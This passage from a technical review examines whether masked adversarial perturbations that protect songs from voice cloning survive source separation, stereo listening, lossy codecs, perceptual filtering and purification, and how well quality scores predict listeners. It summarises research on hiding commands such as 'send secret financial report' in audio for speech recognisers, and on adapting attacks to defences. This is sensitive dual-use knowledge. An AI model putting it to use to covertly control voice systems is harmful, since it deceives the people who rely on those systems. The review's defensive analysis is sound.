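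Source separation may remove most of the perturbation in the bins where the backing track hid it best. A classic way to separate two tracks is to estimate their powers in each bin, P_v for the vocal track and P_b for the backing track, and multiply the amplitude of the mix by P_v/(P_v + P_b). In the example, the backing track needs a level of about 58 dB to produce its threshold, while the vocal track is at only 45 dB, nearly all of it perturbation. Even with perfect estimates of both powers, the separator would reduce the bin by 27 dB. That would leave the perturbation at 18 dB, too faint to hear and probably too faint to affect the encoders. The backing track would leak through at about 31 dB.

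Modern separators are neural networks that don't follow this formula. Demucs, for example, estimates the waveform of each track directly. The calculation is a reason to test these separators, but it doesn't predict what they will do.

The closest test used watermarks. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Separation-First Multi-Stream Audio Watermarking Feasible via Joint Training*, hid a different string of bits in each track of a song, mixed the tracks, separated them again with Demucs and tried to read the bits. Guessing would get 50% of them wrong. Two standard watermarks, WavMark and AudioSeal, had error rates of 30.7% and 19.8%. A third, AURA, did about as well as AudioSeal until the researchers trained it to survive separation:

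| Version of AURA | Wrong bits after separation | SNR before separation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.2% | 30.7 dB |
| Trained with Demucs on speech and music | 15.2% | 28.8 dB |
| Trained further on vocals and accompaniment | 1.25% | 18.6 dB |

Demucs evidently damages faint signals without removing them completely, and a watermark can be trained to survive the damage. But the most robust version had about 16 times the noise power of the standard one, relative to the recording. A protective perturbation that has to survive separation may also need to be stronger, which would make it harder to mask.

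A protective perturbation might tolerate more damage than a watermark, because it only has to push an encoder's output far enough from the correct one, while a watermark decoder must recover exact bits. But Sun and colleagues trained the decoder and chose the separator, and they report that recovery depends on how well the separator suits the watermark. A record company controls neither the copyist's separator nor the encoders.

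The evidence on protective perturbations themselves comes from speech. *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice cloning, applied an anti-cloning perturbation to recordings and then ran them through a version of Demucs built to remove noise. The denoiser helped some cloning models slightly, but in most cases the clones were still less similar to the speaker and lower in quality than clones made from clean recordings. The denoiser itself may cause some of that gap, since *Degrading Voice* (2025) points out that even the best enhancement and separation models lose some of a voice's pitch and timbre. A fair test would also run unprotected recordings through the denoiser.

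Yun, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *MusicMark*, came closer to what a song copyist does by converting the singer's voice in a song while keeping the melody, lyrics and accompaniment. They found that watermarks added after the music was finished were less robust than one built in while a model generated it. Unlike a watermark, which has to survive conversion, a protective perturbation has to spoil it, so their result doesn't tell us whether a protected vocal would still produce a bad cover.

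The most direct remedy is to include separation in the search for δ. The program would mix the protected vocal with its backing track, run the mix through a separator, and compute the identity and lyrics losses on the result. Sun and colleagues found that their error rate still dropped substantially when they left Demucs unchanged and trained only the watermark through it. That is encouraging because a record company can't change a copyist's separator either. As with encoders, the company would probably have to optimise against several separators.

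*MUTE* (2026), which protects speech, instead tries to keep the perturbation in places that filters and denoisers are less likely to touch. It adds the loss

L_stft = ‖δ − ISTFT(M ⊙ STFT(δ))‖²

STFT is the short-time Fourier transform, ISTFT turns its output back into a waveform, and M is a mask that keeps some parts of the spectrum and removes the rest. The loss measures how much of δ lies outside the parts that M keeps, so minimising it pushes δ towards high-energy regions. In a song, this would put more of the perturbation where the voice is strong and less where only the band is playing. That should help the perturbation survive separation and make it less noticeable in a solo vocal, but it gives up much of the masking that the backing track provides.

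A record company could also try to make the separation itself fail. *Adversarial attacks on audio source separation* (2020) reports that imperceptible noise could significantly worsen separation when the attacker knew the model. Separators were robust when the attacker didn't know the model, and a record company usually doesn't.

For an a cappella release, the company can run the search again with the voice as the only masker. This should make the vocal sound cleaner, but if the stricter limit on the perturbation also weakens the protection, copyists will prefer the a cappella version to the song.

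### Different sounds in each ear

Chen and colleagues describe a song as having the voice in one channel and the backing track in the other, but they merge the two into mono before computing SNR and PESQ. Someone listening to the two-channel version on headphones would hear the voice and the perturbation in one ear and the backing track in the other.

If the perturbation and the accompaniment played in opposite ears, the accompaniment would hide very little, because most masking happens inside the cochlea and each cochlea receives mainly the sound at its own ear. *Left hemispheric dominance during auditory processing in a noisy environment* compared how much a masker raised listeners' thresholds when it played in the same ear as the test sound or in the opposite ear. Masking from the opposite ear was far smaller, and the researchers plotted it on a scale ten times finer.

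Music in the opposite ear can still slow people's responses to a sound. Shirakura, Kawase and colleagues (2021), in *Different contra-sound effects between noise and music stimuli*, asked 15 people to press a button whenever they heard a 250 Hz tone in the left ear. Jazz piano in the right ear slowed their responses more than noise did, even though the researchers filtered both to remove most of the sound below 2,000 Hz. They suggest that music may draw attention away from the tone. But the tone was at 70 dB and easy to hear, and they measured response times, not thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show that music in one ear can hide a sound in the other.

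Over loudspeakers, both ears hear both channels, which restores much of the masking. Commercial mixes also rarely put the voice on one side, although some 1960s stereo records did. Engineers usually put the lead vocal equally in both channels, so it seems to come from the centre, and spread guitars, keyboards and backing singers to the sides.

This common layout causes a smaller problem called binaural unmasking. The brain compares the signals from the two ears, and a faint sound is easier to hear when its difference between the ears doesn't match the masker's. To measure this, experimenters first play the same tone and noise to both ears. They then invert either the tone or the noise in one ear, so that peaks become troughs, and find how much fainter the tone can get while listeners still hear it. *Masking level differences under two different measurement conditions* (Cekic, Mujdeci and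 colleagues, 2024) tested 100 adults aged 19 to 25. Inverting the tone lowered the hearing threshold for the tone by an average of 10.3 dB, and inverting the noise lowered it by 6.7 dB.

The inverted noise is the closer match for a commercial song, because the vocal and its perturbation are identical in both ears while the band isn't. If the full 6.7 dB applies, the backing track's threshold falls from 50 dB to 43.3 dB. A perturbation at 45 dB, which the program calculated to be 5 dB below the threshold, is then 1.7 dB above it.

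The real effect could be smaller, because instruments at the sides usually differ between the ears without being inverted, and engineers tend to keep the bass and kick drum in the centre, where they cause little unmasking. The effect also shrinks at high frequencies. But it could also be larger. *A Comparison of Behavioral Methods for Indexing the Auditory Processing* notes that narrow bands of noise generally produce much more unmasking than broad ones. Held notes also concentrate their energy in narrow bands, so a synthesiser chord spread across both channels might hide less than its level suggests.

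A mono mix can't reveal any of this, because both ears receive the same signal. Chen and colleagues' quality scores therefore apply to an unusually favourable arrangement. They acknowledge that their joint threshold is a simplification, since masking between several channels is hard to model.

Unmasking affects only the part of the perturbation that the band masks. The voice and the perturbation come from the same place, so the voice masks it just as well. A more careful program could compute the backing track's threshold separately for the left and right channels of the finished mix, then use the lower of the two. This would account for a guitar that is loud on the left but nearly absent on the right. The program could also lower the threshold by several decibels at low frequencies to allow for unmasking. A headphone test with the real stereo mix would show whether that margin was large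 enough.

### Rests and thin passages

A listener may notice a perturbation during a short rest even if the band covers it everywhere else, and once listeners have noticed a hiss, they know what to listen for. People can follow a conversation in a noisy room partly for the same reason, because they catch words when the noise briefly drops.

When the band rests, its forward masking fades completely within 100 to 200 milliseconds, however loud the band was, according to *Enhancement of forward suppression begins in the ventral cochlear nucleus*. At 120 beats per minute, a one-beat rest lasts 500 milliseconds, so the band doesn't mask the perturbation for at least 300 of them.

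Much of the masking disappears even sooner. In *Tinnitus and Other Auditory Problems*, listeners heard a 400-millisecond burst of noise followed by a very short tone at 2,000 Hz. The faintest tone that a middle-aged reference group could hear was, on average, 27 dB quieter 50 milliseconds after the noise than 5 milliseconds after it. If a chord can hide a perturbation as loud as 45 dB just after the chord stops, the same decline would mean that 45 milliseconds later it could hide only perturbations up to about 18 dB.

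How long masking lasts after a masker stops also depends on the masker's length. *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli* used very short maskers and measured their effect up to 20 milliseconds later. Earlier studies used maskers of 100 to 500 milliseconds and found masking after 100 milliseconds or more, a difference the paper attributes to duration. A dry woodblock hit should therefore cover much less of the following silence than a long chord that suddenly stops.

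The end of a rest hides a perturbation no better, because backward masking is so brief. *PsyAcoustX*, which presents a software package for hearing experiments, lists attention and confusion between the earlier and later sounds as likely causes of this masking. The effect could be even smaller for someone who has played the song many times, because the band's return may confuse them less.

SongBsAb computes the joint threshold frame by frame, so the threshold falls when the accompaniment stops, but its penalty is averaged over the whole recording. A 300-millisecond gap makes up 3% of a ten-second excerpt. If the perturbation were 10 dB too strong in every bin during that gap and nowhere else, the average excess would be only 0.3 dB.

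The program could give those frames more weight or switch the perturbation off during them, but this might weaken the protection. Any loss would probably be greater for lyrics than for identity. SVC systems often average a singer's identity over several recordings, and Chen and colleagues found that protecting one of a singer's ten recordings still reduced successful imitation by more than 32%. A few unprotected moments within a recording may also do limited harm to identity protection. Lyric encoders process the words as they occur, so any words sung while the perturbation is off would probably stay intelligible.

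A producer could instead let a chord or some reverberation ring through the rest. This changes the music, which may be unacceptable if the silence was there for effect. When a singer sings a whole line unaccompanied, only the voice can mask the perturbation.

### A new balance

An engineer with access to the separate tracks can change the balance between voice and band after the program has computed the perturbation. Suppose the strongest nearby note in the backing track is at 1,000 Hz and 80 dB SPL, and the voice hides almost nothing in that region. The program has placed the perturbation 5 dB below the joint threshold in two bins, one at the note's own frequency and the other two Bark higher, at about 1,350 Hz. The engineer then turns the backing track down by 6 dB. Qin and colleagues' formula gives these results:

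| | 1,000 Hz | 1,350 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the original mix | 71.6 dB | 47.2 dB |
| Perturbation | 66.6 dB | 42.2 dB |
| Threshold with the backing track 6 dB lower | 65.6 dB | 36.8 dB |
| Perturbation relative to the new threshold | 1.0 dB above | 5.4 dB above |

At 1,000 Hz, the threshold falls by 6 dB, as the note does. At 1,350 Hz it falls by 10.4 dB, because masking from a quieter sound also spreads less towards higher frequencies. If the engineer raised the vocal by 6 dB instead, the balance would be the same, but the perturbation would be only 1 dB above the threshold in both bins.

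If the backing track was originally as loud as the vocal, turning it down by 6 dB would lower the song's SNR by only 2 dB. These figures come from a hearing model, and Chen and colleagues did not test how changing the balance affects quality.

Remastering usually starts from the finished stereo mix, so it mostly preserves the balance between voice and band at any one frequency. But remastering can still expose a perturbation that relies on a masker at another frequency. In the original mix above, boosting everything over 1,200 Hz by 6 dB would leave the note at 1,000 Hz unchanged but raise the perturbation at 1,350 Hz to 48.2 dB, which is 1 dB above its threshold. Compressing the dynamic range can also expose a perturbation during a rest, because it makes quiet passages louder and can raise the perturbation above the threshold in quiet.

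A new arrangement can remove the masker. A perturbation computed for a full rock band may be plainly audible in an acoustic version with a single guitar, even if the vocal recording is the same. A company that plans several versions in advance can compute the joint threshold for each and use the lowest value in every bin, so that the sparsest version sets the limit for all of them.

Running the search again for each release would make better use of that release's arrangement. This requires a clean copy of the vocal, because adding a second perturbation to a protected vocal would leave the first one in place. Chen and colleagues already suggest that song owners keep an unaltered version for licensed voice conversion, with a different watermark for each licensee to trace leaks.

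Neither approach helps with unofficial remixes. A DJ who extracts the protected vocal and puts it over a sparse beat can make the perturbation audible, and may damage it by changing the song's speed or pitch. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a group of distortions that included such changes, resampling and echoes raised the error rate of their most robust watermark from 1.25% to 31.6%. If protective perturbations are equally fragile, a remix could make the vocal sound worse and make it easier to copy.

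## Do compression and perceptual filtering remove a masked perturbation?

Compression and perceptual filtering usually remove part of a masked perturbation, but rarely all of it. A lossy codec such as MP3 saves space by storing sound less precisely where its hearing model predicts that nobody will notice, which is also where a masked perturbation lies. A perfect codec would turn any two recordings that sound identical into the same file, so it would remove every inaudible perturbation. Real codecs fall well short of this, partly because they round most sounds instead of deleting them.

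### What a codec keeps

Suppose a codec stores the strength of each frequency component as a multiple of 10, and a perturbation adds 2 to every component. A component of 31 becomes 33, the codec stores both as 30, and the perturbation disappears. But a component of 34 becomes 36, which the codec stores as 40 instead of 30, so the perturbation is now five times as large. If the components are spread evenly between multiples of 10, adding 2 changes the stored value in two cases out of ten, each time by 10. The average change is still 2. (MP3 uses wider steps for larger values, but the principle is the same.)

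Rounding therefore makes the perturbation noisier without removing it on average, even when the perturbation is weaker than the codec's noise. Rounding to multiples of 10 adds noise with an average power of 10²/12, or about 8.3, while the perturbation has a power of 4. A neural network combines many components, so some of the perturbation's effect can remain despite the noise.

A codec rounds near-silent components to zero. If the music contributes 1 to a frequency bin and the perturbation contributes 2, for example, the codec rounds the total to zero and both are lost. A codec therefore does more damage to a perturbation that has a frequency bin almost to itself than to one that shares the bin with strong sound.

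The codec's hearing model may also set a different masking threshold from the one used to shape the perturbation. For a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, Qin and colleagues' formula allows a perturbation of up to 51.6 dB at the tone's own frequency, while the simplified coder model described earlier allows only about 31 dB of noise. A codec using that model would preserve a 50 dB perturbation almost intact, because 50 dB is well above the model's threshold for audibility. Bit rate also affects how much of the perturbation survives, because an encoder with plenty of bits can keep its noise well below its threshold, while one with too few has to exceed the threshold and damage the music as well.

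Tests on speech recognisers show the same mixture of removal and damage. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that MP3 reduced transcription errors in attacked speech but increased them in speech with ordinary noise. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared MP3 and Opus, a codec common in internet calls, with codecs based on neural networks. They attacked two recognisers and measured the percentage of words each got wrong:

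| Processing before recognition | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, then Mimi (neural codec) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Compressing the attacked audio with MP3 or Opus halved Whisper's errors but left wav2vec 2.0 with more errors than the attack alone had caused. The likely reason is that the bit rates, 8 kilobits per second for MP3 and 4.5 for Opus, were low enough to badly degrade speech. Music services use far higher rates, which should degrade both the song and the perturbation less.

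The neural codecs describe sound with entries from a series of learned lists, each correcting what the previous ones missed. Using few lists damaged the speech and using many preserved more of the perturbation, so intermediate settings worked best. That advantage largely disappeared when Prescott and colleagues made the attack account for the codec's rounding. They limited the perturbations by max norm and didn't use masking, so their results don't show how well the codecs would remove a masked perturbation.

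An attacker can also design a perturbation to survive MP3 compression, but this makes it larger. Carlini and Wagner included compression in their search and, when computing the gradient, treated it as if it left the audio unchanged. This made the individual steps inaccurate, but the errors averaged out over many steps. The resulting perturbations survived MP3 with about 15 dB more distortion, which means the largest change to any sample was more than five times as large. A perturbation that was barely inaudible before such an increase would be hard to hide after it.

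### Deleting what people can't hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues built a stricter filter to defend Kaldi, the speech recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues had attacked. Their system, Dompteur, computes a masking threshold H with MPEG's first procedure and compares it with the level S of the incoming audio in every frame n and frequency bin k:

M(n,k) = 0 if S(n,k) ≤ H(n,k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

The filter multiplies the spectrum by M, which deletes every bin at or below the limit. When the margin Φ is 0 dB, the filter deletes only sound that is inaudible according to the hearing model. Higher values also delete some audible sound. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech carries little information.

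Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained Kaldi from scratch on the filtered audio. Retraining mattered because the ordinary version had learned to use sounds that people can't hear, and its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% on filtered speech. The retrained system's error rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so perceptual filtering at Φ = 0 reduced accuracy only slightly. At Φ = 14 dB the error rate was 7.83%.

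The original masked attack never succeeded against Dompteur. Eisenhofer and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, so that the search ignored bins the filter would delete and worked on the rest. They tried to make 50 five-second clips produce the sentence "send secret financial report", ran each attack at four learning rates and kept the least noisy success. The SNR here is an average over segments of 16 milliseconds and covers only successful attacks:

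| System and attack | Successes, speech | SNR, speech | Successes, music | SNR, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no masking | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 45 of 50 | 23.26 dB |
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB | 3 of 50 | 28.06 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB | 50 of 50 | 26.35 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB | 45 of 50 | 16.03 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB | 3 of 50 | 1.94 dB |

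The paper's main result is that Dompteur forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise, which is the difference between the masked attack on Kaldi (8.71 dB) and the attack on Dompteur at Φ = 12 (−15.62 dB). That figure rests on two successful clips out of 50. With the filter set to the hearing threshold, all 50 attacks succeeded, and the perturbations were only about 5 dB stronger than the masked ones. At Φ = 14 no attack on speech succeeded, although Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that attacks on other clips or better attacks might.

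In music, the filter at Φ = 0 didn't force the attacker to use more noise. The SNR was 3 dB higher than for the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. Higher margins made the perturbation much stronger, but at Φ = 12 it was still slightly weaker than the music. Eisenhofer and colleagues warn against comparing these SNRs with those for speech, because the level of their music clips varied more. They found that the absolute amount of perturbation was similar in both, and that the clips sounded similarly distorted.

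### Why attacks remain possible

Dompteur limits where an attacker can hide a perturbation, but it has to let audible sound through. An attacker can still play a spoken command, which no filter can block without also rejecting genuine commands. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore aimed to make attacks noticeable, since a command hidden in loud noise is much less useful to an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion.

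The filter also can't separate speech from perturbation within one bin. If a 45 dB perturbation is added to the 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz from the earlier example, the total stays close to 60 dB and the whole bin passes. At 1,170 Hz, where the threshold is 32 dB, the filter would delete a 30 dB perturbation if the bin contained nothing else. A masked perturbation can therefore survive at Φ = 0 if it stays close to strong components of the speech. The attacker in these tests ignored deleted bins but apparently didn't try to keep the perturbation masked in the others, so an attack that did might be less noticeable.

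Where a masked perturbation lies thus matters as much as how strong it is. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) describes a system with two settings for protecting speech from cloning. The strict setting alters only bins where the speech itself is below the masking threshold. A filter like Dompteur's, using the same threshold, would delete nearly all of that perturbation. The looser setting also lets bins above the threshold change by a few decibels, which strengthens the protection but somewhat reduces quality. Changing a bin by 1 dB can amount to adding a signal 18 dB below the speech in that bin, and the filter would let that change through.

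If a copyist used encoders trained like Dompteur, the record company would be in the same position as someone attacking Dompteur. The company might still spoil the cover, but perhaps only with a perturbation that fans could hear.

### Could listeners hear the difference?

Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online for a MUSHRA test, in which listeners rate several versions of a clip from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately poor version called the anchor. The test used two clips each of speech, music and birdsong. For each clip, participants rated the original, the anchor, a masked attack on Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12. They listened on a computer with headphones or loudspeakers.

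The version people heard explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong, and the results held for both kinds of listening device. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur forces perturbations into the audible range.

These percentages overstate the effect of the defence because they include the original and the anchor. The researchers had excluded anyone who failed to tell those two apart, so a large overall difference was almost guaranteed. Comparing the masked attack on Kaldi directly with each attack on Dompteur would be a better test. However, the choice of clips favoured the attacker, since the researchers used those with the least noise at Φ = 12. At that setting, the SNR for speech is −15.62 dB, so the perturbation typically has about 36 times the power of the speech and listeners would easily hear it.

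### Processing a protected song

Chen and colleagues tested whether a copyist could weaken SongBsAb's perturbation by processing the protected vocals before conversion. They tried MP3 and AAC compression at several quality settings, white noise at SNRs of 10 to 30 dB, and AudioPure, a generative noise remover. Every method weakened the protection, but SongBsAb still reduced successful conversions by more than 87% overall.

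That figure is less reassuring for a singer who mainly wants to prevent imitation. A conversion counts as successful overall only if it keeps both the target singer's voice and the original words, so it fails if either is spoiled. But a copyist who takes the words and melody from an unprotected song needs only the singer's voice. For identity alone, the lowest reduction was just above 52%, compared with 88.1% without processing in the main test on Lora-SVC. For lyrics alone, it was just above 51%, compared with 92.2%.

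Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the protection survived. Processing changes the recording without using information about the original voice or words, so it may move the encoders' output towards yet another singer or text. It also lowers the quality of the vocal, and SVC models tend to produce worse imitations from poor recordings. Some of the remaining protection may therefore come from the processing itself.

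In another test, a more determined copyist ran an optimisation like SongBsAb's in reverse to restore the voice and the words. Successful conversions still fell by 99%. The copyist could only estimate the change needed to recover the singer's voice, and adding a second perturbation further degraded the recording.

In their codec tests, Chen and colleagues compressed vocals, whereas a music service commonly compresses the finished song and the copyist separates the vocal afterwards. In the mix, the backing track raises the codec's masking threshold, so the codec may round the sound more coarsely in the frequency bins where SongBsAb puts its strongest perturbation. But those bins also contain strong music, so they are less likely to be rounded to zero. Finding out which effect matters more would require compressing the mix and then separating the vocal.

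### Purification after 2025

Ordinary denoising often fails to defeat a protective perturbation. *SafeSpeech* (2025), a system for protecting speech, remained effective against both a traditional denoiser and Demucs. The paper attributes this to the loss of some of the speaker's timbre and speech sounds. But *RoVo* (2025) warns that speech enhancement can neutralise perturbations even when nobody intends it as an attack.

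Better purification weakens protective perturbations considerably. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested three speech protections against six voice-cloning systems. They used 739 clones that had passed at least one speaker-verification system when made from clean speech. They then measured how often one such system accepted clones made from protected recordings, with and without purification by a generative model:

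| Protection | No purification | AudioPure | Fan and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16.4% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 77.7% | 86.1% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.9% | 71.2% | 83.0% |

VoiceGuard, the only one of the three that uses a psychoacoustic model, gave the strongest protection before purification, but most clones passed afterwards. Masking therefore doesn't seem to make a perturbation much harder to remove. Simple processing such as filtering and smoothing was far less effective than the best generative models, with average acceptance rates of at most about 26%.

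Fan and colleagues found that existing purifiers left speech muffled and made different speakers' voice features more alike. Their own system tries to correct this damage, and 20 listeners judged voice clones made with it closer to the real speakers than clones made with earlier purifiers. That result undermines one of Chen and colleagues' reasons for expecting SongBsAb to survive purification. If its protection depends partly on purifiers damaging the recording, it will weaken as they improve sound quality.

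The two groups measured different things when they tested AudioPure, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. SongBsAb's 87% combines voice and lyrics, while Fan and colleagues tested only the voice, for which SongBsAb's lowest reduction was 52%. Fan and colleagues also adapted AudioPure to the kind of speech they were testing. Singing has longer vowels and a wider range of pitch, so a purifier trained on speech may damage it more. Fan and colleagues tested no songs, so how well SongBsAb would resist a purifier made for singing is still unknown.

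Chen and colleagues suggest that a defender can include known kinds of processing in every step of the search, much as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3. This may not be enough against newer purifiers. When Fan and colleagues gave the protector full knowledge of their system, one verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones. A record company also has to choose its perturbation before releasing the song, and a copyist who keeps the file can try each new purifier on it.

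## How well do objective scores predict what listeners hear?

Objective scores, which a program computes by comparing the altered recording with the original, only roughly predict what listeners hear. They work best for comparing the same kind of noise at different levels. They are much less reliable for comparing different kinds of change, such as a hiss and a shift in pitch, or for deciding whether a very faint change is audible.

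### What the scores compute

SNR ignores masking, and it can be low even when the music sounds fine. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Aware Attack*, point out that adding a copy of a song to itself only makes the song louder. The "perturbation" is then as powerful as the song, so the SNR is 0 dB. Before asking listeners, Eisenhofer and colleagues estimated quality with segmental SNR, which averages the ratio over short segments. It catches noise in quiet passages better than SNR does but still ignores frequency.

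Log-spectral distance (LSD) compares the spectra of the two recordings in decibels. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, define it as the mean squared difference:

LSD = [1 / (T·F)] · Σₜ Σₖ [L_x′(t,k) − L_x(t,k)]²

L is the level in each bin, T is the number of frames and F is the number of frequency bins. Because the score uses decibels, it is very sensitive to changes in nearly silent bins. For example, the music in one bin might be at −20 dB and the perturbation at 0 dB, just under a threshold in quiet of 3 dB. The perturbation raises the level by 20 dB, which adds 400 to the sum, although nobody should hear the change. Another bin might contain a 60 dB tone and noise at 50 dB. The noise raises the level by only 0.4 dB and adds less than 0.2, but it is probably audible, because a tone that loud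 hides noise only up to about 40 dB.

The mean excess over the masking threshold, φ, avoids this problem by counting only the part of the perturbation above the threshold, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the threshold.

PEMO-Q simulates more of the ear, turning each of the two recordings into a pattern over time, frequency and modulation (how quickly the loudness in each band rises and falls). The correlation between the patterns measures their similarity, and a formula fitted to listeners' ratings converts that correlation into a quality grade. The formula doesn't always suit new recordings. In *Towards a perceptual distance metric for auditory stimuli* (2020), the correlation agreed better with listeners than the grade did.

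Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), a common score for computer-generated music, doesn't model the ear at all. A neural network trained on audio turns short stretches of sound into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe them. A program then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets of embeddings:

FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FAD depends on which network supplies the embeddings. Because the means and covariances discard the order of events, a click during a rest counts the same as a click under a drum hit if both change the embeddings equally. An adversarial perturbation may also change the embeddings a lot without changing what people hear, since that is how it misleads other networks, and FAD would then exaggerate the audible difference.

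### PESQ on a song

PESQ predicts how people would rate speech over a telephone. The standard that defines it, the ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), covers handset calls and speech codecs with a bandwidth of 3.1 kHz. The program filters the original and altered recordings as a handset would, estimates how loud the differences between them would seem, and converts the result into a predicted rating. According to ITU (2007), the simulated handset strongly attenuates sound below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz. This removes much of a song's bass, kick drum and cymbals, along with any perturbation at those frequencies.

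A wideband version of PESQ covers 50 to 7,000 Hz, so it still cannot detect a hiss at 10,000 Hz. Until the ITU corrected the fault in 2018, this version's software also passed audio to its loudness model at the wrong level, which made scores 0.8 points too low on average. That error is more than twice the gap between the two versions of E2E-VGuard, the voice protection described earlier. Scores within one study remain comparable if the researchers used the same software throughout, but scores from different papers may not be.

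The ITU withdrew PESQ in January 2024 and now recommends its successor, POLQA, which is also a speech measure.

PESQ is still more informative about music than its origins suggest. *Objective Measures of Perceptual Audio Quality Reviewed* (Torcoli, Kastner and Herre, 2021) compared a range of scores with ratings from 14 listening tests, half on compressed audio and half on sounds that software had separated from a mix. Many of the recordings contained music. In each group, PESQ and PEMO-Q both had average correlations of 0.72 to 0.77 with listeners' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Measures based only on signal power, which are closely related to SNR, were mostly in the bottom third. POLQA, the successor to PESQ, did worse on compressed audio than on separated sounds, so switching to it wouldn't necessarily help with songs.

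The 2f-model predicted listeners' ratings best, with correlations of 0.90 for compressed audio and 0.86 for separated sounds. It combines an estimate of how much distortion is noticeable with a measure of how much the loudness fluctuations change. It would be sensible to try it on protected songs, but Torcoli and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations.

Their recordings ranged from poor to excellent, and they warn against applying the results to small impairments. A score can easily separate a badly damaged song from a clean one without showing whether a faint hiss is audible. SongBsAb's PESQ scores of around 4 therefore suggest good quality, but they don't show that the perturbation is inaudible.

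The choice of recordings also matters. In *Can we still use PEAQ?* (2022), PEMO-Q and PEAQ, an older standard for compressed audio, both correlated only weakly with listeners' ratings. ViSQOL Audio, which compares simulated patterns of activity in the auditory nerve, did much better. After retraining the step that converts PEAQ's measurements into a score, the researchers concluded that PEAQ's hearing model was still acceptable. A metric can therefore predict ratings poorly because of a bad conversion formula as well as a bad model of the ear.

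### Scores that share the optimiser's threshold

A low φ is weak evidence if the program used the same masking threshold to shape the perturbation. Let θ be the program's threshold and θ* the listener's real one. If the search pushes the perturbation right up to θ in some bin, then

reported excess = max(θ − θ, 0) = 0

real excess = max(θ − θ*, 0)

In the earlier example of noise under an 80 dB tone, noise at the limit set by Qin and colleagues' formula would have a reported excess of zero but a real excess of almost 16 dB. A low φ shows that the optimisation worked, but any error in the threshold affects both the perturbation and its score. Scoring with a different hearing model can reveal the error only where the two models' predictions differ.

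Masking thresholds can still help in judging noise. Torcoli and colleagues also tested the noise-to-mask ratio, which compares the difference between two recordings with a masking threshold. It was the only measure with a correlation above 0.80 on a listening test that used music with random noise in place of everything above a certain frequency. But nobody had optimised that noise to stay under the threshold, so the score was an independent check.

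SNR and φ can also disagree about which perturbation is better. Schönherr and colleagues measured both for different tolerances λ:

| λ | SNR | φ for speech | φ for music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 15.88 dB | 10.11 dB | 4.92 dB |
| 40 dB | 17.93 dB | 6.53 dB | 3.56 dB |
| 20 dB | 21.76 dB | 5.49 dB | 3.39 dB |
| 0 dB | 19.38 dB | 3.05 dB | 2.02 dB |

The 20 dB setting had the best SNR, but 0 dB had the best φ, even though its perturbations had about 1.7 times as much power relative to the recording. This is likely because a strict limit makes the search take more steps, which add noise, but keeps more of that noise under loud sounds.

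The comparison isn't exact, because the SNRs cover only successful attacks while φ covers every recording in the test sets. At λ = 0 most of the attacks failed, and a failed attack may leave the recording nearly unchanged, which would lower φ. Listeners gave λ = 0 a slightly higher average rating than 20 dB, but the difference wasn't significant, so the ratings don't show which score was right.

Ettenhofer and colleagues provide a clearer case against SNR, since their listeners preferred the masked perturbations despite their much lower SNR.

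### Comparing scores with 200 listeners

Liu and colleagues tested several scores on altered music. They took 10-second clips from three music collections and changed them in six ways:

- random noise with a limit on its total power;
- random noise with a limit on its largest sample;
- noise in one randomly chosen Bark band;
- a pitch shift of up to five semitones;
- a speed change of up to 20%;
- compression of the dynamic range.

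The study used 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. The listeners were 200 volunteers, 50 of them with a background in music. At least five people rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a separate forced-choice test, volunteers heard an original and two altered versions, and chose the version that sounded closer to the original. Each version's score was the number of times listeners chose it.

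Liu and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between each objective score and the listeners' choices. This correlation compares rankings, so 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Score | Correlation with forced choices |
|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q | 0.31 |
| LSD | 0.32 |
| FAD with VGGish, a general audio network | 0.33 |
| FAD with MERT, a network trained on music | 0.44 |
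| MERT with a simple trained layer | 0.55 |
| PAMT, Liu and colleagues' model | 0.65 |

Correlations with the 1-to-5 ratings were lower, from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for FAD with MERT. Three models designed for speech did at most slightly better than SNR. PEMO-Q, which uses a detailed model of hearing, did about as well as LSD, a one-line formula.

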